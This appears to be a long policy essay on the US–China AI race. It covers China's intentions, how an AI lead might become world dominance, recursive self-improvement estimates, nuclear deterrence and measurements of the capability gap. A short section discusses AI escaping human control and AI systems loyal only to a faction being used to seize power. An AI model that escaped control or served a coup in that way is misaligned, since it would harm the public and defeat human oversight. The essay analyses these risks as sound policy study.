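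Bill Drexel goes further in *Promethean Rivalry*, arguing that both countries believe AI could be decisive for future military advantage, and that many decision-makers on both sides feel locked in a struggle for it. If he is right, China is competing in earnest and the race is not just an American invention. Edelman is not enthusiastic about the race metaphor, but he also thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he sees it partly as a justification for policies that officials already wanted.

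But a country can race to build military AI without racing to build superintelligence. Software that steers a swarm of drones or picks out targets on a radar screen can do its job very well and be useless for anything else. An army that believes AI will decide wars will probably want the best general models too, once it finds uses for them. So far, the public military evidence shows that China wants AI weapons, which is worrying in itself, but doesn't show whether its generals want AGI.

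### The companies that name AGI as their goal

The chief executive of Alibaba, a technology giant best known for online shopping, has described AGI as the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The same paper lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, collects the Zhipu and Tencent statements.

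The author has the impression that Chinese companies are coming round to AGI but not to superintelligence. Chan's view in June was slightly different, that AGI was not the overriding goal even for most Chinese founders who talk about it. Both are outsiders' judgments of a whole industry, and opinions may have shifted in the months between them. Zhipu's aim of self-training matters more than a general declaration in favour of AGI, since self-training is what would drive an intelligence explosion. Companies everywhere also have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, because doing so impresses investors and recruits.

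What the companies say and do is poor evidence of the government's intentions. Alibaba names AGI as its goal but also publishes model weights to win users, so either side could cite it in the debate over whether China is racing to build AGI. If Beijing ever decided to pursue AGI as fast as possible, though, it could direct firms that already have that goal and staff who know how to work towards it.

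### Could China be racing in secret?

Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has yet imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. They add that China does not seem to be talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". However, a well-hidden project would leave the same public record as no project.

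However, a sudden turn to secrecy can itself attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. If China's best developers suddenly stopped releasing their models and papers, foreign rivals would notice within weeks. A secret project could still run alongside the open ones, but it would compete with them for a limited supply of advanced chips.

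### Superintelligence in Chinese debate

Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that experts used to say with some confidence that China was not "AGI-pilled". That became harder to say in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and the article did not call for slowing AI development.

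A government that believes an intelligence explosion could kill everyone has a strong reason not to start one, and also a reason to make sure nobody else starts one first. The *Qiushi* article is therefore good news for anyone hoping to negotiate about safety, but it weakens the reassuring argument that China won't race towards superintelligence because it doesn't believe in it.

(Diplomats' use of the phrase shows much less. When the foreign ministry said in September that it "attaches importance" to Trump's term "super intelligence", as reported in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), it was being polite about the American president's new name for AI.)

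In December, senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the American executives' calls for a slower pace. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a major state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy. He would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, rather than AI progress in general. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, rather than powerful people with vested interests, to determine the pace. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also reports that the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Officials in Washington may find it hard to distinguish this opposition to a slowdown from an effort to speed up, though the two are different.

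### What elite students thought in 2024

In their April 2024 survey of about 1,000 Tsinghua and Peking University students, Corvino and Li found broad optimism about AI. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Forty-three percent of the students opposed a six-month worldwide pause on large AI systems, while 35 percent supported one. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Only 17 percent thought it could eventually threaten the human race.

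Still, more than 85 percent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and about 61 percent thought safety required cooperation with the United States. These two answers deserve the least trust because they match the government's own position. The students had to provide their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, so some may have given the answers they considered safe.

The survey had no question about racing the United States or about what the winner would gain. The students answered nine months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese AI famous, and most of them are years away from leading any organization. An older survey that Corvino and Li cite, by the Beijing-based Center for Long-Term AI, covered students and scholars in AI-related fields. Three quarters of them thought human-level or stronger AI was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. People who expect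 it that late would see little reason to race, though some of them have surely moved their estimates earlier since then.

### How a false belief could come true

The United States might speed up its own AI development and cut off China's supply of chips because Washington wrongly believes that China is racing towards superintelligence. This policy has no obvious stopping point. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the country could think about slowing down once it was further ahead, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough.

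The Chinese government can't observe American motives. It sees a rival that has announced a race for global dominance and is withholding chips that could be used in hospitals as well as weapons laboratories. After that, even an American offer to slow down looks suspicious, because it would preserve the American lead. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media described them as a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee.

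Beijing also wants to protect itself against being cut off from foreign suppliers. It is spending heavily to make its own chips and has told its planners to reduce the country's dependence on foreigners. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati names self-reliance and the spread of AI as themes of the new plan. So far the aim is defensive, but chips that replace American ones can also train a frontier model, and officials who fear an American superintelligence may decide to use them for that.

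Washington sees China's new chips and larger models and concludes that it was right all along. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That belief can justify even tighter controls, which Beijing can read as further proof of hostility. Both countries are now racing, in a security dilemma that began with Washington's mistaken belief that they already were.

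Even modest suspicion can lead a government to race when it would prefer mutual restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If it thinks the other will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds one third. A government that sees a 40 percent chance that its rival is racing will race too, and once the rival notices, it will also become more suspicious.

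The dominance claim can also change these payoffs. A government that expects the winner to rule the world might value racing alone at 5 or more, above mutual restraint. It would then race whatever it believed about the other side, so correcting a false belief about its rival would not change its decision.

American pressure may have made self-reliance more urgent for China, but it did not create China's wish to lead. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that Chinese ambitions in high technology go back decades, and Beijing set its goal of leading in AI five years before the chip controls of 2022. The United States, too, has not always behaved like a country in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

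Drexel believes the competition for dominance is already unavoidable, so he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. If he is right, American restraint would only shrink that lead, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, his remedy could bring about the race he takes for granted. Which view is right depends on whether China would push less hard for frontier AI if it felt less threatened, which nobody has properly tested. Many Americans assume they know the answer. Thompson writes that people in and around the AI industry have repeatedly admitted to him that they were not experts on China, then defended American strategy by saying that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't.

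## How a lead in AI would have to turn into dominance

A government that expects the winner of the AI race to rule the world may want to race regardless of what its rival does. That expectation is reasonable only if a country could turn better AI into power over other countries, and people who predict dominance tend to say little about how it could.

The prediction goes back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argued that much depends on how fast AI gets from human level to superintelligence. If this takes many years, several competitors can probably get there at around the same time. If it takes days or weeks, the first to start may finish before anyone else has begun, and would then have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Ten years later, Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the United States and China, and Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz, in a LessWrong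 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, thinks both men were describing a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States has to keep up with China. But he calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating, because it jumps from a lead in AI to military domination. The complete chain has six links:

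1. One country gets ahead in AI.
2. Its AI speeds up its AI research, so the gap widens.
3. The better AI gives it superior weapons, cyber operations or economic output.
4. This happens before rivals can copy, steal or sabotage the AI.
5. The country can use its advantage against a state with nuclear weapons.
6. People in that country still control the AI.

The dominance claim needs all six links to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. A government could hardly ignore a 26 percent chance of foreign domination, but it would be wrong to plan as though domination were certain. The links also affect one another. A very fast intelligence explosion would give rivals less time to catch up, but also give the leader less time to make sure it could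 control what it had built.

Getting ahead looks like the easy part, because some country is nearly always ahead in something. But the lead that matters most for the later steps toward dominance is in AI that can do AI research.

### How quickly a lead could grow

If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, a country with a six-month lead is one and a half doublings ahead, so its score is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times its rival's. Suppose the leader's AI then takes over much of the research, and its score starts to double every month while the rival's still doubles every four. After six months, the leader's score has doubled six times, while the rival's has only reached the level the leader was at when the speed-up began. The leader's score is now 2^6, or 64, times the rival's.

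What happens after that depends on the follower, whose score in this table starts at 1:

| Time | Leader's score | Follower's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| After 6 months | 181 | 2.8 | 64 |
| After 12 months, if the follower never speeds up | 11,585 | 8 | 1,448 |
| After 12 months, if the follower speeds up at month 6 | 11,585 | 181 | 64 |

If the follower makes the same breakthrough six months after the leader, the ratio stays at 64. It keeps growing only if the follower can't repeat what the leader did.

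A ratio of 64 does not necessarily mean overwhelming power, because it is a ratio of scores and its size depends on the choice of measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number, rises by about the same number of points whenever developers multiply their training compute by a given factor. Estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) put the gain at about 27 points for 64 times as much compute and about 7 points for 2.8 times as much, but nobody knows how many points amount to a victory.

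The power a country gains from a lead in AI also depends on what the extra ability is for, so a small lead in one task might be decisive when a huge lead in another might not be. A model that writes reports 64 times faster gives a country almost nothing if reports were already arriving faster than anyone could read them. But a model only slightly better than its rivals could matter enormously if it were the first able to break into an enemy's command network.

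### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

For a lead in AI to grow faster and faster, AI has to keep speeding up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues study whether this could become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if developers stop adding researchers and chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. They show that a self-sustaining acceleration isn't guaranteed, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too certain when he wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

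One model of AI progress is a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more of the research, and the research finds better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by one percent. Multiplying the elasticities and adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find gives the strength of the loop. If the strength is above 1, progress accelerates by itself, but if it is below 1, progress slows down unless developers keep adding people and chips.

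To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues need three numbers:

- **The return to research** is about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of algorithms on ability** is about 6.5. If developers multiply the efficiency of their algorithms by 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*), their models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch index.
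- **The effect of ability on research**, *r*, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index. This is the number that nobody has measured well.

The loop sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × *r* is greater than 1, so *r* has to exceed about 0.15. This means each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from what engineers say about how much AI helps them, that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That puts the loop at about 0.6 (6.5 × 0.09), which speeds up research but isn't enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

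Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a rough calculation. They also think that *r* has been rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon. But the threshold may be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out of their calculation because they expect it to be a small part of research spending. If total research effort is growing much faster than before, and algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return to research has fallen below 1 and each point has to contribute more than 15 percent.

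AI developers report larger gains, but their figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The same paper cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure how much code people produce, which may have little to do with how useful that code is. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

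METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It also criticises Anthropic for missing the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it. So the surveys may exaggerate the present speed-up, and anyone waiting for full automation may notice the acceleration too late.

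People at Anthropic now have trouble checking code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If writing code took half of a researcher's working time and AI made it eight times faster, the researcher would finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

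Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company was handing over a growing share of AI development to its models, but that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was "not inevitable". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that the company thinks a stall is unlikely because it has not seen the trend flatten so far. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Even if he is right, the successor might be only a little better than the model that trained it. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much each model's improvements help it to improve the next.

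A strong feedback loop does not necessarily widen the gap between two countries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which several research organisations share their improvements. In this model, the field can become self-amplifying even when no organisation is self-amplifying alone. If AI research works like this, published papers and open-weight models would speed up progress in both countries. A country that kept its discoveries secret to protect its lead might weaken the feedback it was relying on.

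A shortage of compute could slow the leader down. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck. Even if AI produced thousands of good ideas, progress would be limited by how quickly they could be tested. But the country with more chips could run more experiments, so the gap might widen even without an intelligence explosion.

### From better models to weapons and wealth

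AI that excels at AI research could still be of little use to an army. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding ways to make AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most valuable work requires. The narrow abilities could improve quickly while the broad ones improve slowly. A country might then be far ahead on every test of AI research but gain little military or economic advantage from it.

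Even with broadly capable AI, a country would still have to turn ideas into working weapons, as the political scientist James Fearon discusses in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). If an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, engineers would have to set up factories and production lines, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. That would take thousands of decisions by people with different knowledge and aims. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry radically more efficient. He thinks success would probably depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

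The United States could lead in AI and still be slower to produce what AI designs. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, said in Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States. He also thinks China is in the best position to turn what AI discovers into physical products. If American AI designed a new drone six months before Chinese AI did, but American industry took three years to produce it in large numbers and Chinese industry took two, China would have the drones six months before the United States.

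An army also has to adopt AI before it can benefit from it. Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* treats adoption as a separate race. Even after armies adopt AI, it may not favour the attacker. Fearon guesses that better targeting would help defenders more, because attacking troops have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. He points to Ukraine, where drones have helped to hold back a larger army.

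Cyber operations largely avoid the delay, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. If one country could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would become much more powerful, at least briefly. Fearon says he doesn't know whether this is realistic. If instead both sides broke into each other's systems, neither could trust its equipment to work in a war, and both might become more reluctant to start one. Still, a sudden, one-sided cyber advantage looks like the most promising route to dominance, because a lead of only a few months could be long enough to gain it.

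Economic output is a slower route. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on spreading a technology through its economy than on inventing it first. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which raise productivity only after many industries have learned to use them, often over decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, which made better use of computers throughout its economy. Ding thinks a large supply of ordinary engineers mattered more in these cases than a few brilliant inventors.

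If AI follows this pattern, being six months ahead at the frontier matters little in a process that takes decades. The early evidence fits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. (Ding's theory doesn't automatically favour China, which he has described as worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.)

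Believers in an intelligence explosion can object that AI, unlike electricity, could help people adopt it. Firms took decades to rebuild their factories around electric motors, partly because managers and workers had to learn how. Superintelligent AI could presumably do much of that learning for them. This is a good objection for office work, where an AI might replace a person at a keyboard without any new equipment. It is weaker for steelworks and shipyards, which matter more in a war.

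Kahl expects neither country to win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, he forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", a world with two AI powers that have different strengths. American companies would keep their lead in the most advanced AI services. Chinese companies would spread slightly less advanced but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines, factories and infrastructure. He thinks Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China made this outcome more likely.

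His forecast extends an existing pattern, in which the United States dominates services such as finance and China dominates manufacturing. The forecast is plausible for that reason, but it also relies on the assumption that AI will not break the pattern. People who expect an intelligence explosion would reject that assumption.

### Whether the leader would have enough time

If a country needs ten years to exploit its lead in AI, and its rival will have the same AI in one year, the lead is no use. Dan Wang, who wrote a book on China's engineering culture, is sceptical of the dominance claim for this reason. In a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, he writes that if American laboratories built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be well placed to follow closely. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, he doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly, just as it could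 not keep one on the atomic bomb.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years, much longer than a six-month lead, but it did not gain control over the Soviet Union. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the monopoly led to an arms race that put the United States in greater danger than ever before. President Kennedy put the chance of disaster during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at "1 in 3 to even". Believers in the dominance claim can reply that the Americans had few bombs then and never tried to use them to stop the Soviet programme, and that a government with superintelligence might be more ruthless or have a better weapon. But dominance would then also require the leading country to be willing to threaten its rival during the short time when a threat would work.

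Rivals could also steal the AI. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spies could make any advantage short-lived. A follower that stole a model's weights could skip years of work, though it would still need enough chips to run the model at scale.

Sabotage is riskier. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably stop a rival's AI programme, and an attack on data centres in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. Neither government is likely to risk that in ordinary circumstances over something that looks like a software project. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept the risk, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might act against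 Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

The leader benefits if others don't notice its intelligence explosion until it is too late to interfere. In the *Recursive Criticality* model, this could happen because AI research can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible. But the leader might not notice either, which would leave it less time to prepare to use its advantage.

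### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

China's nuclear weapons are perhaps the hardest problem for the claim that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world. Kahl describes China's current nuclear build-up as an attempt to reach parity with the United States and Russia.

Fearon's argument starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a country threaten to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If enough of a country's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability, invading it is extremely dangerous however strong the invader is. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. It can still deter an invasion without an ally, and it has continued its nuclear programme despite American superiority in nearly every kind of weapon. AI that made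 the American economy several times larger would add to an already enormous advantage that has failed to stop that programme.

To escape this situation, the country with the better AI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would need to find and hit submarines, missile launchers on lorries, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons, and each attempt was independent, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

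The defender could make an attack harder still by building thousands of decoys, moving its launchers at random, keeping its command computers off every network, and sending orders by radio using random codes that exist only on paper. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in large lakes that enemy ships can't reach, such as Lake Baikal in Russia and Lake Qinghai in China. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors quickly enough may be beyond any computer, however intelligent the software.

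A missile shield would face similar problems. Missiles that change course in flight would be very hard to intercept, especially among decoys, and a bomb doesn't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. A country could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI could detect all the smuggling.

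Several writers are less confident that nuclear weapons will remain safe from attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner and others worry that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile shield. The worry about locating weapons deserves to be taken seriously, because submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly by hiding, and AI is good at finding faint patterns in huge quantities of data. Rendall and colleagues also report fears for command systems. An undetected submarine can't retaliate if it never receives the order to fire, so an attacker might not need to find every weapon.

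Fearon's argument about attacks on command systems is the weakest part of his case. He says the effects of such an attack would be temporary, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But an attacker might be able to do enough of this with communications down for a few hours. Fearon also says he would be surprised if there were no clever way to protect the radio links. This is a guess, though it may well be a good one, since simple precautions such as paper codes are hard to defeat from a distance.

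Scholars disagree more deeply about how far anyone can reason about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon compares this way of arguing to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, it can defeat every defence and no policy makes sense. Racing wouldn't make sense either, he adds, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. He admits he has no defence to offer against AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply, fairly, that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be probable.

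Fearon seems right about AI that is merely much better than today's, and nobody can say much about godlike AI. But even if the leader could disarm its rival, it would need enough confidence in that ability to risk its own cities on an operation that had never been tried, and its main source of reassurance would be the same AI. A cautious government would probably decline. However, Fearon's case assumes that the rival has time to respond. If AI improved faster than navies could build decoys and rewire their command systems, a safe second-strike force might become vulnerable within months.

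Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would never work. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both make this point in their chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A government that believed its deterrent was about to fail might strike first. The countermeasures that Fearon finds reassuring, such as countries hiding nuclear bombs in each other's ports, would also be dangerous.

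Nuclear weapons also leave some room for coercion. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid the stronger one. A country with much better AI could therefore win disputes that mattered little to its rival, but it would be far from dominating the world, because it would struggle to impose its will on anything the rival considered vital.

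Mateusz also points out that the United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He counts Iraq as a third failure, which is more debatable, because the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein. None of these opponents had nuclear weapons. If dominance means being able to dictate how other societies live without losing the support of voters at home, it requires far more than winning battles.

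### Who would control the AI

The final link is easy to overlook because people say "America wins" as though the country would be using the AI. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay on this point. When Amodei writes about safety, he warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that the same systems will obediently serve the Chinese state. If neither country can reliably control superintelligence, being first to build it may bring no national advantage at all. (Whether this is a reason not to race is a separate question.)

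The AI could also obey the wrong people. Fearon cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who describe how the head of an AI project, a president or a group of officers might create a workforce of AI systems loyal to them alone and use it to seize power. Most Americans would then have lost, even though someone in America had won. A faster intelligence explosion would leave fewer people able to keep up with what the AI was doing, so the conditions that favour dominance over other countries also favour a coup.

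### What the weak version can do without

The weak version of the claim, that a lead in AI is an advantage, requires far less. One country has to be ahead in some useful respect, and its AI has to improve its weapons, cyber operations or economy at least a little. The gap doesn't have to widen, so no intelligence explosion is needed. If rivals catch up later, the leader keeps the profits it made and the intelligence it gathered while ahead. It doesn't need to overcome nuclear deterrence, and it needs only as much control over its AI as any company needs over a product that people rely on. The weak version is also compatible with Kahl's forecast, because two countries can benefit from leading in different areas at the same time.

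A possibility between the two versions gets less attention than either. Mateusz calls it a non-decisive advantage, one that improves a country's chances in a war or a negotiation without letting it dictate the outcome. The country would need superior weapons or cyber operations, and enough time to use them before rivals caught up, but not an intelligence explosion or a way around nuclear deterrence. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better AI targeting might disable American forces in the western Pacific in the first days. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the war began during that time.

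## How large the American lead is and how quickly it is lost

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Estimates for individual models vary, starting at about two months, mainly because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks AI progress with its Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that time, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

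Epoch AI also publishes a figure of four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last day on which the world's best model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, a generous rule. When Epoch required the open model to score higher on the actual test results, the lag grew to six months.

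The measured lag also depends on the starting date. In April 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6 on the index. That was eight months after GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Epoch's method counts from when a better model appeared, so it puts Kimi five months behind rather than eight.

A third calculation uses the scores. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the frontier rises 8 points in about seven months.

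In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI uses a statistical method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from all the results, assuming that the odds of success rise exponentially with the difference between the two. It then measures the lag by checking when American models reached the same ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

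A sudden cyber advantage looks like the most promising way to turn a short lead into power. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks and with simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

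GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers its general and cyber abilities, and also quotes Zhipu's own claims about its coding. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. These are the results for the one model:

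| Who measured | What they tested | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber ability overall | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

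AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The next Chinese contender, Moonshot's Kimi K3, fell well short of that jump. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly in July and found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the entire attack once in ten attempts, which is still alarming for a model that anyone can download. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. By October the best open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

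### Why the estimates disagree

The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't do this with questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares both kinds of test, estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself on cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published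 scores.

Percentages make the gap look smaller still. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3 percent on a set of tests called LiveBench, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But scores bunch together as models approach full marks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 99 and 96 percent on one of CAISI's mathematics tests but were 34 points apart on PortBench. A gap of 3 percent could therefore mean a lead of a few weeks or most of a year.

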